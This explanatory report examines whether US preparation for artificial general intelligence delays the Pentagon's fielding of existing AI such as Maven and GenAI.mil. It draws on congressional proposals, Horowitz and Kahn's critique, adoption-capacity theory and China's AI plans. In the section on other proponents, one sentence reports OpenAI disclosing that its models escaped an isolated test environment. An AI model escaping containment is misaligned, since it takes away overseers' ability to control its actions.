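# Does preparing for AGI delay the military use of existing AI?

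## What do AGI, existing military AI and fielding mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that would match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Armed forces already use AI for particular jobs, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, predicting which engine will fail next, sorting intelligence reports and drafting paperwork. In recent years American defence scholars, officials and legislators have argued about how to divide effort between preparing for AGI and getting AI that already works to the troops. Most of the argument is American, though China and the war in Ukraine come up often. Much of it depends on a few words that people use loosely.

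### AGI and superintelligence

There is no agreed test for AGI, and two official U.S. documents define it quite differently. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". *S. 2604* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Mike Rounds of South Dakota, requires much less, defining AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". It distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which engineers design for specific tasks in one defined area.

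The words "most" and "potential" make the Rounds definition loose enough that someone reading it generously could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. That argument is much harder to make from the commission's wording, the second half of which fits superintelligence better than AGI. So two people who disagree about whether it is too early to prepare for AGI may be thinking of different systems.

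In ordinary technical usage, superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly everything. AI developers mostly use the word for something hypothetical, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Military examples of AGI and superintelligence have to be hypothetical. An AGI would be a single system that could take over any desk job in a division headquarters. It could read intelligence reports, plan resupply, write orders and repair software, and it could learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a good officer would. A superintelligence might find a way into an enemy's command network that the best human team would never have found, and the next day design a submarine that the best human engineers would never have thought of.

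### Existing AI and frontier models

Existing AI is AI that already works well enough to buy and use. A simple example is the image recognition that keeps a small drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. A much larger example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). Maven combines intelligence from many sources, and commanders use it to follow the battlefield and direct their forces. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for that work.

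A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. The Pentagon's central office for fielding AI, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists both among its projects and offers them to all Pentagon personnel through a website called GenAI.mil, on networks cleared for sensitive work. The CDAO has also started work on agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its timeline includes a project with Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for US operations in Asia and the Pacific, that was to deploy its first targeting agents within a year.

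"Frontier" is a relative term, so the models it covers change with each new release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which includes a voluntary framework for AI developers. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to devise a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as frontier models. The order does not affect what counts as AGI.

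The meaning of "existing AI" also changes. When the Pentagon started Project Maven, which grew into the Maven Smart System, in 2017, working military AI meant image recognition software that marked trucks and people in drone footage so that analysts didn't have to watch all of it. In 2026 it includes frontier models that often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day. A program that could write code, summarise a captured document and find flaws in a plan would have sounded close to AGI in 2017, but is now an office tool. Fielding "what works" therefore means fielding more capable systems each year, even when the wording of the demand stays the same, and some of what planners treat as preparation for the future becomes a purchasing decision for their successors.

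### Fielding and adoption

Fielding means giving a system to units that use it in their real work, with the training, support and money to keep it running. A trial is more limited, and even a successful one can leave units without the system once the visiting engineers go home. The combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations around the world, have helped the CDAO test new technology in the field and deploy it. Breaking Defense (2025) gives the example of an early version of CJADC2, the Pentagon's project to link the sensors and weapons of all the services into one command system.

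This is why it matters whether a system is a "program of record", meaning a programme with formal requirements and an established place in the Pentagon's budget plans. An experiment has to seek new funding each time. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders directed their staff to make the Maven Smart System a program of record. Vincent attributes much of that year's surge in Maven's use and funding to the directive, which is some evidence that a system's formal status matters as well as its software.

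An organisation adopts a technology when it fields it and then changes its habits, staffing and doctrine to benefit from it. An army headquarters that receives Maven, trains its people on it and has someone to call when it breaks has fielded the system. If the headquarters then moves half its targeting staff to other work, rewrites its procedures and promotes the officers who are good at the new way of working, it has adopted Maven. Access alone is weaker than either fielding or adoption. For example, GenAI.mil gives a supply sergeant access to a frontier model, but the battalion may go on ordering spare parts as before.

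Much of the work of adopting AI has little to do with AI itself. For example, cleaning up decades of incompatible maintenance records takes a military longer than buying a model. Andrew Mapes, now the second-ranking official in the CDAO, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the AI the office was deploying would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order". Mapes also said that future growth would need computing infrastructure.

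### How AGI entered defence talk

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report every year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for American security, a task that continues through its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The commissioners unanimously approved the report containing the AGI recommendation, as their chairman said at its release in Cleveland (2024), *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*.

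Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating". DX is the higher of two priority ratings for US government orders, and a supplier must fill a DX order before ordinary defence orders and commercial ones. Where chips or electrical equipment are scarce, a DX rating for an AGI project could therefore delay other military orders.

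Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained it to Axios (2025) a few months later. He expected the work to run through contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. China was the reason for haste. Kuiken had told the other commissioners to assume that Chinese progress could surprise the United States at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This is a case for getting to AGI first, and it includes little about what a military would do with AGI after that.

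Rounds took a different approach in the bill of July 2025, a version of which Congress later enacted. The bill would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an AGI steering committee by April 2026 and have it report to Congress by the end of January 2027, but it included no project to build anything. The committee would study where AI models were heading, how far adversaries had got towards AGI, what AGI could do for the US military, and how to defend against an enemy that had it. It would also write a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AGI, with ethical limits, measurable goals and an estimate of the resources needed. The arrangement would expire at the end of 2027.

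AGI preparation is the work that a government does now for AI much stronger than today's: forecasting, watching for warning signs, planning for contingencies, protecting models from theft, and building defences against an adversary's AI. The steering committee is a good example. The commission's project would go well beyond preparation by paying companies to reach AGI. People on both sides of the argument sometimes conflate the two, but they should be kept separate because they need very different resources. A committee takes up senior officials' time, while a Manhattan Project uses money, electricity, chips and engineers on an industrial scale.

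### Who decides

Several officials and organisations share control over what AI the US military uses. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, sets priorities and can reorganise the offices that work on them. The deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, has the largest role in running the department. The services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) train and equip the forces and buy most of what those forces use. The Army is therefore unlikely to use a tool it does not want to pay for, even if the Secretary supports it.

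The CDAO provides shared tools and data platforms but has no command over the services. On 14 August 2025 Feinberg moved it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The stated purpose was to drive the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), and the CDAO (2025) announced that the move would speed up the change across the department. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense that the move was a demotion. He thought it could work only if AI already had enough momentum in the services to continue without a powerful central office. Hegseth consolidated further in January 2026. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* describes a single structure under Emil Michael, the under secretary and chief technology officer, that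 includes the CDAO, the research agency DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology.

Congress acts mainly through two kinds of annual law. The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets defence policy. It can create an office, order a study, forbid a purchase or authorise a level of spending. The appropriations acts provide the money, so a programme that the NDAA supports can still receive no funding.

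The membership list in the Rounds bill gives some idea of how many people have a say. It names thirteen senior officials, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The others include the second-ranking officers of the services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of the CDAO.

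### "Super Intelligence" as a government label

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term keeps the definition of AI already in US law: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This made the vocabulary more confusing, because "Super Intelligence" now includes software such as a program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes.

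The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) advised clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless the government or Congress changes them separately. The president's science adviser must also propose a new legal definition of SI, so the meaning could change. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to keep writing "artificial intelligence" and to reserve "super intelligence" for a model that comes close to deserving the name. Giella found several agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same web page.

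The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and moving its website from AI.mil to SI.mil. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) carries the announcement, in which the Pentagon promised that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption. The office is still responsible for getting AI tools to troops "at speed and scale", and it still supports Maven and the department's main data platform. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, was referring to fielding when he said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, have given their chief AI officers new titles, so the Pentagon's change is part of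 a government-wide exercise.

The Pentagon says that only the name changed, but outsiders now have less information to check that against. Vincent reported in late November that the office's new website listed just two officials, and that spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. Still, nothing public points to a new mission, and Vincent is clear that the new term does not mark a technical milestone. In Pentagon documents from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" is best read as AI in general. A large budget for it is not evidence that the Pentagon is preparing for AGI, and most of the tools it pays for may be ordinary.

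One side argues that the Pentagon would do more good by spending the money, attention and officials' time that go into AGI preparation on fielding AI that already works. The other side replies that no amount of fielding existing AI prepares a country for a capability jump. A capability jump is a rise in what AI can do that is too fast or too large for ordinary planning and procurement to keep up with.

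## Who says that AGI preparation delays useful AI, and what is the argument?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case that AGI preparation delays useful AI in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 26 September 2025. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who called the CDAO's move a demotion, now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania. Kahn is a researcher at Georgetown University. They mainly criticize the race to build AGI, so parts of their argument apply only indirectly to AGI preparation.

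### Horowitz and Kahn's case

Horowitz and Kahn think Washington has become fixated on AGI. They cite Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who told a hearing in September 2024 that AGI was "here and now", and Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, who called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. They also cite the U.S.-China commission's Manhattan Project and the Rounds bill. They think the fixation has also influenced policy. Officials under President Biden wrote executive orders partly out of concern that AGI was close, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favours frontier models and new infrastructure, though it avoids the term AGI.

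The case for racing, as they describe it, is that an AGI could improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up with whoever had it first. They answer that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as winning. They also think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon. The leading models of 2025 still reasoned shallowly, lacked long-term memory and made things up, and they saw GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, as an ordinary advance.

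This last part of the article has aged badly because frontier models have improved so much since 2025. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on models being weak. Horowitz and Kahn also say that even a transformative model would have an effect only as people adopted it, as happened with electricity and the car engine.

They therefore want Washington to put practical uses first. Public employees of all kinds would get training in AI, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. The government would modernise its data and computing infrastructure, including in the national security agencies. It would probably also need to spend billions of dollars on procurement over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon. Many of the uses they have in mind are mundane, such as predictive maintenance, logistics and acquisition paperwork. Outside government, they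 want more support for university researchers, who lack the computing power of the big companies.

Horowitz and Kahn do not want officials to stop thinking about AGI. Horowitz was himself a series editor of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which the research organisation RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania in the same month as the article. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that some of the best policies for AI today, such as funding research and expanding the power supply, would bring more advanced systems sooner. People who quote the article tend to leave out these concessions. The article's condition is that the pursuit of AGI must "not come at the expense of near-term adoption", which a small forecasting team or a steering committee could easily meet.

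The article does not measure the cost in its title. Horowitz and Kahn give no figure for government spending on AGI and name no programme that lost money or people to it. They blame the government's slow adoption of AI on decades of separate data systems and bureaucratic process. They also report estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilots never reach production, and they attribute private-sector failures to poor integration and tools that do not fit the problem. Those obstacles would remain even if people in Washington stopped talking about AGI.

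Horowitz makes a more careful version of the argument in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. When the host asked about technology executives who expect one country's arrival at AGI to change war permanently, Horowitz replied that this view relies on two questionable assumptions. The first is that AGI is a single threshold that brings an immediate jump in capabilities once crossed. AI might instead keep improving without any such moment, and he thinks people could still be arguing in fifteen years about whether AGI had arrived. The second is that "technical breakthroughs are the same thing as government adoption", which he thinks the history of military innovation contradicts.

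Horowitz doesn't rule out a jump in capabilities. If AGI were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, he says, it would lead to many breakthroughs, perhaps in batteries, materials or finding submarines, though nobody could know in advance which would come when. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the government will be slow to adopt them, while China will make them later but adopt them faster. He attributes the American lag to old bureaucracy, the budgeting system and relations between the executive and Congress, and doesn't list AGI preparation as a cause.

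### Who else makes the argument

Advice to limit work on AGI predates the current models. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, completed *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* for the Pentagon's research office. JASON advised that the Pentagon's AGI portfolio "should be modest" because the field was not advancing rapidly. It thought that using AI to augment people was much more promising and deserved significant support. FAS (2017), the Federation of American Scientists, summarised the study and drew attention to what JASON saw as a potential obstacle to military use. Neural networks could fail in ways that people had little intuition for, and it was unclear whether engineers could validate them as they validate other software.

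JASON could treat AGI as a small, separate research field. That is much harder now, because companies trying to build AGI also make the frontier models that the Pentagon has put on its desktops. Private efforts to build AGI have produced some of the existing AI that critics of those efforts want the military to use.

Several similar pieces appeared in the summer of 2025. On 21 July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, published a commentary arguing that America will not beat China just because its models score better on benchmarks, and that the countries that learn to get from invention to widespread adoption will benefit most. Nine days later, CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) argued that AGI is an arbitrary term of interest mainly to industry insiders, and that the country lacks a deliberate, evidence-based strategy for deployment. This second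 piece is about national AI policy in general, so it supports the military argument only indirectly. CNAS has no single position on the matter. In a later commentary, its researchers Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan urged Washington not to ignore a "warning shot" after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment.

The best-known piece of that summer was a New York Times essay by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI policy in his office. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes their worry that Silicon Valley, in its enthusiasm for AGI, is "bypassing crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exist". Schmidt and Xu thought China was much more focused on using what it had. In a video interview on Dailymotion, Xu repeated that Americans tend to see AGI as the finishing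 line.

Schmidt's view had changed quickly. A few months earlier, he had written in the Wall Street Journal that AI as capable as the world's top scientists was likely by the end of the decade. In March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he had also opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but for a different reason. He and two co-authors feared that a government-backed sprint would backfire, and proposed deterrence and international cooperation instead. So a person can oppose racing to AGI while believing that AGI is near. Schmidt also has money at stake. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, an investigation by the campaign group Tech Transparency Project, describes his personal and business connections with the Chinese industry whose progress he warns about.

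Scholars made the point again at an October 2025 conference, which Henry and Shattuck (2025) describe in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*. Participants called the AGI race ill-defined and said it distracted from spreading current AI. Some thought companies and investors were promoting the race because they profit from it. Yet participants also recommended extensive scenario planning for AGI, which is a form of AGI preparation. The conference is weak independent support because it took place at Horowitz's university less than two weeks after his article appeared. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) makes a similar argument but is mostly about the civilian economy. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, presents a related view, in which getting AI into national security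 organisations is one of five separate races.

Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, and an officer in the Army Reserve. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) describes him as preferring near-term, applied systems to "blind faith" in AGI. Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a 'Fundraising Shtick'* quotes him as saying that secular people in Silicon Valley are using AGI to fill "the God-shaped hole in their heart". In March 2026, during the war in Iran, he called for fielding large numbers of experimental systems and accepting that few would matter. By his count, the United States built 154 types of airframe in the Second World War, and perhaps ten mattered.

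Palantir makes its money from existing AI, so one would expect Sankar to prefer it. But in an opening statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Sankar blamed delay on "broken" defence innovation and procurement (Sankar, 2025).

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of Project Maven and then of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the CDAO. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, told senators that no other senior officer had set up and led two Pentagon organisations dedicated to fielding AI. He therefore has both experience of fielding AI and a reputation tied to it. In an interview for Sandhills Sentinel's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters*, he called the reality of military AI "far less cinematic and far more useful" than science fiction. But in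 comments that Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he called it "ludicrous" even to suggest putting a current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

Sankar and Shanahan both prefer practical AI to talk of AGI, but this is a weaker claim than saying that preparing for AGI delays the military's use of existing AI. Someone can think talk of AGI is silly without believing it has delayed any drone or maintenance program.

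### The argument in four premises

For AGI preparation to delay useful AI, four things have to be true of the same resource:

1. The resource is scarce, and both AGI preparation and fielding need it.
2. AGI preparation uses a meaningful amount of it.
3. Without AGI preparation, the resource would go to fielding and do more good there.
4. The delay to fielding does harm.

The first premise would gain support if a fielding programme stalled because an AGI project was using resources the programme needed. It would be weaker if the two drew on separate money or people, or if the same work served both purposes. Some advocates of AGI preparation do not think it competes with fielding existing AI. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) warns that there may be only three years left to act, and proposes a strategy to "protect", "promote" and "prepare", in which "promote" refers to defence AI adoption.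 This is only modest evidence that the two are compatible, because advocates usually list everything they want without addressing the trade-offs.

Testing the second premise requires numbers from budgets, staff lists and calendars. If the thirteen officials named in the Rounds bill each gave a steering committee four hours a month, together they would spend 624 hours a year on it. That is about a third of one person's working year, a trivial share of the Pentagon's labour. But the deputy secretary's 48 hours would be worth more than most people's, and the staff who write the papers would spend far longer. The premise could easily be true for the attention of a few people even if it is false for labour in general.

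The third premise claims both that resources taken from AGI preparation would go to fielding existing AI and that they would speed up the fielding. People who make the argument rarely defend the first claim. Money that Congress saves on an AGI study might pay for a ship, and an engineer released from an AGI project might join a company. The second claim can also fail, because extra people might achieve nothing if a system is waiting for a contract or for usable data. The best evidence for the premise would be a case in which an office dropped its AGI work, moved the people to a fielding project and delivered the system sooner.

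The other claim is that fielding existing AI is a better use of resources than preparing for AGI. An audit can't settle this, because the value of preparation depends on how likely a jump in AI capability is and how much preparation would help if one came. Horowitz and Kahn think a jump is unlikely soon. Someone who expects one within a few years could accept all their facts about adoption and still disagree.

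Evidence for the fourth premise would be units that did worse because they lacked a tool they could have had, or a rival that got it first. The premise would be weaker if the early version was unreliable and waiting kept troops from depending on it. There also has to be a delay. *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil by June 2026, about six months after its launch. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that adoption was still under 50 percent. Neither figure measures whether any unit now works differently.

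### Which resource is scarce?

The argument is weakest when the resource is money, at least against preparation in the narrow sense. A committee and some forecasting cost very little compared with the billions that Horowitz and Kahn want for procurement. The large sums go into computing infrastructure, and Henry and Shattuck attribute those bets to private companies rather than the government. Horowitz and Kahn also note that OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to let agencies use their language models almost for free. The money argument would be far stronger against the commission's Manhattan Project. Budget documents showing funds moving from a fielding programme to an AGI programme would confirm it.

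Leaders' time is a better candidate, because Congress cannot appropriate more of it. In September 2025, a month after taking over the CDAO, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael said that up to half his time was going into rethinking how the Pentagon deploys AI. His goal was to put AI on 3 million desktops, according to Defense One's *Pentagon CTO wants AI on every desktop in 6 to 9 months* (2025). By December, he was preparing to supply commercial AI directly to users on the ground, DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

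The White House's AI advisers do not seem to have been preoccupied with AGI in that period either. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks, an investor who was then special adviser for AI, said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that month that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* notes, so neither adviser was a disinterested judge of the industry. Still, they are among the people AGI would have had to distract for the argument to hold. Many of Horowitz and Kahn's examples come from Congress, which may have paid more attention to AGI but does not field military AI.

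Preparation and fielding may compete most directly for skilled staff. Someone who can judge whether a new model could plan a cyberattack could probably also judge whether a targeting tool is ready for a brigade. Even JASON, which wanted little spent on AGI, wanted the Pentagon to have knowledgeable staff to track the fastest-moving areas of AI. Vacancies and backlogs in the offices that test AI would support this version of the argument, particularly if testers had left for AGI work. But what testers learn from stronger models may also make them better at testing ordinary ones, so AGI work could set fielding back by less than the hours spent on it.

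Computing power is scarce by several accounts. McSpadden, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who worked in intelligence, calls it the biggest constraint on operational AI in an article for Stars and Stripes, and wants a single command to manage it. The article never mentions AGI. McSpadden complains that access is uneven and that nobody has a clear picture of who in the department needs what. Without one, it would be hard to show that AGI work was taking computing power from anyone. Forecasting and contingency planning need very little computing power, but training an AGI would need enormous amounts, so the commission's project, with its DX rating, could compete for chips with efforts to field existing AI.

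Priorities can be scarce too, because an organisation can put only a few aims first. If a strategy named AGI as the goal, programme managers might neglect maintenance software even with plenty of money. The evidence for this depends heavily on interpretation. CNAS took the absence of the term "AGI" from the AI Action Plan as a good sign, while Horowitz and Kahn took the plan's emphasis on frontier AI as part of the fixation on AGI. The Pentagon's language in 2026 is easier to interpret. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* describes deals to use the services of eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, in classified settings. Becoming an "AI-first fighting force" in this way is about using AI now. A directive that ranked AGI above fielding existing AI, followed by a fall in orders for ordinary tools, would be good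 evidence that preparing for AGI causes delay.

The last resource is commanders' willingness to buy now. A commander who expects much better AI soon has a reason to wait. Suppose a tool would save a headquarters 100 hours of work a month, and a much better one will arrive in eighteen months. Waiting would lose the headquarters 1,800 hours of saved work. It makes sense only if buying the first tool, training people on it and then replacing it would cost more than those hours are worth. Interviews or procurement files in which commanders gave future AI as their reason for delay would confirm that this happens.

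Cancelling AGI preparation would not end this hesitation, because it comes from expecting better AI, and ordinary progress is enough to create that expectation. The same expectation can also be a reason to buy now. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, recommends steady orders for large numbers of cheap, short-lived drones even while their autonomy software is imperfect. The hardware would then be ready when the software improved, and the force could absorb "sudden AGI-driven design leaps" much faster than one that started from nothing.

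## Why might using AI well matter more than inventing it first?

Horowitz studied how armed forces take up inventions long before he wrote about AGI, and that work led him to the view that a breakthrough changes little until somebody adopts it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reached a similar view by studying how electricity and computers spread through whole economies.

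### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that which states adopt a military innovation and benefit from it depends largely on whether they can pay for it and make the organisational changes it requires. Those changes are hardest when the innovation threatens an armed force's idea of its main job or the status of its leading officers. Under this theory, which he calls adoption-capacity theory, an innovation shifts the balance of power when some states can meet both demands and their rivals can't.

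His best-known case is the aircraft carrier, which he returns to in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, worked out that a carrier was a moving airfield that could strike on its own, and they got more out of it than Britain did.

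Knowing how carriers should be used was not enough to use them well either. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 Horowitz thought the Chinese navy was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work. Running the ship, launching and recovering aircraft, and coordinating with the rest of a fleet are difficult. Most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

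The carrier suits the argument for adoption unusually well because it required so much reorganisation. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive, but even a crude one gave its owner enormous power without much change to the rest of the armed forces, and Horowitz finds that they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. So in his theory, whether using a technology well matters more than having it early depends on how much an organisation must change to benefit.

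AI could be easy or hard for militaries to adopt. Horowitz expected Project Maven's video analysis to be fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. He contrasts it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot. The US military declined to fund it, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance. The article covers only narrow AI over the following two decades, so applying the theory to AGI needs a separate argument.

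### The long wait for electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) start from the economic concept of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only when people change other things around it. Electricity is the standard example. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

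Much of the delay in benefiting from electricity came from the need to redesign factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts saved very little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. That required better machine tools, power stations and people who knew how to design such a factory.

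Armed forces were also slow to adopt electricity. The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in the Franco-Prussian War. By 1914, only about half of the British battlefleet had director firing, in which one central controller fires all the guns together electrically. Ding and Dafoe think electricity did not spread across a wide range of military uses until the Second World War.

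Horowitz also compares AI to the internal combustion engine. The engine reached the battlefield in the tanks of the First World War, but the Germans did not combine tanks with their other forces to full effect until the Second. In 2018 he thought military AI had not reached the stage of the first tank. Military AI has reached that stage now, given how widely American commanders use Maven, but this doesn't show how close anyone is to using AI as effectively as the Germans used tanks in 1940.

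Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military gains most from a technology when it can draw on the engineers, suppliers and infrastructure of a strong civilian industry in that technology. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia could not exploit electricity as Britain did. It took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

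Horowitz suggested, as one of several scenarios, that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries. Ding and Dafoe disagree, arguing that an army with one dynamo has not adopted electricity, and that slow, difficult adoption favours countries with stronger industry.

Their theory supports putting the use of AI ahead of its invention, but it also weakens the case for the Pentagon to hurry. If the main benefits take decades and nobody can foresee which uses will matter, rushing an early tool into service may gain little. Much of the important work would also happen outside the Pentagon, in universities, power companies and ordinary firms. Horowitz and Kahn's proposals for university research fit the theory better than their procurement proposals do.

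The half-century lag is probably a poor forecast for AI, because software needs no wiring and GenAI.mil spread through the Pentagon within months. But its users have yet to reorganize their work around it, much as factory owners installed electric motors before rearranging their factories.

### Does China put adoption first?

Horowitz worries that China will adopt AI faster even if American companies invent more of it. The best evidence about Chinese intentions is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus, from China's cabinet, the State Council. The State Council wants AI agents and "new generation smart terminal devices" to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and China to become a "smart society" by 2035.

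Much of the document resembles Ding's account of electricity. The State Council tells companies to build AI into their structures and business processes, and calls for skills training, application pilot bases and more tolerance of failed trials. But it also promotes invention, calling for new model designs and very large computing clusters.

The headline targets are less impressive than they look, because they count smart terminals, which include phones, computers, cars, household devices and wearables. China could get a long way towards 70 percent as families replace their phones, without any factory changing how it works. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Australia, points out that Beijing has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. Without a defined measure, officials can easily report success. Local officials have nonetheless promised to beat the target.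 The Chongqing Municipal Government's local AI Plus plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), sets targets of more than 70 percent by 2026 and more than 80 percent by 2027.

AI Plus is also a civilian plan. Its six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Defence is not among them, although the governance section includes a brief call to use AI for national security.

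China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–30, adopted in March 2026, prioritises the People's Liberation Army's (PLA's) move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. This is an aim and does not show that the PLA has fielded anything.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, makes the more direct claim that Chinese government agencies face far fewer testing delays than the American military. But he names no system that the PLA has fielded as a result, and less testing could mean that units receive tools that fail. The claim that China's military is ahead in adoption therefore rests mostly on civilian targets and a statement of intent. Delivery figures, or exercises in which ordinary units relied on AI, would be much better evidence.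 The carrier is a reason for caution, since the PLA had plenty of money and ambition for that too.

### China's interest in AGI

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI". VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly describes officials who want to spread AI that they can monitor and steer. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan also emphasizes broad deployment.

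Yet the plan also commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and reads "explore" as a sign of caution. The reference takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document, according to the blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

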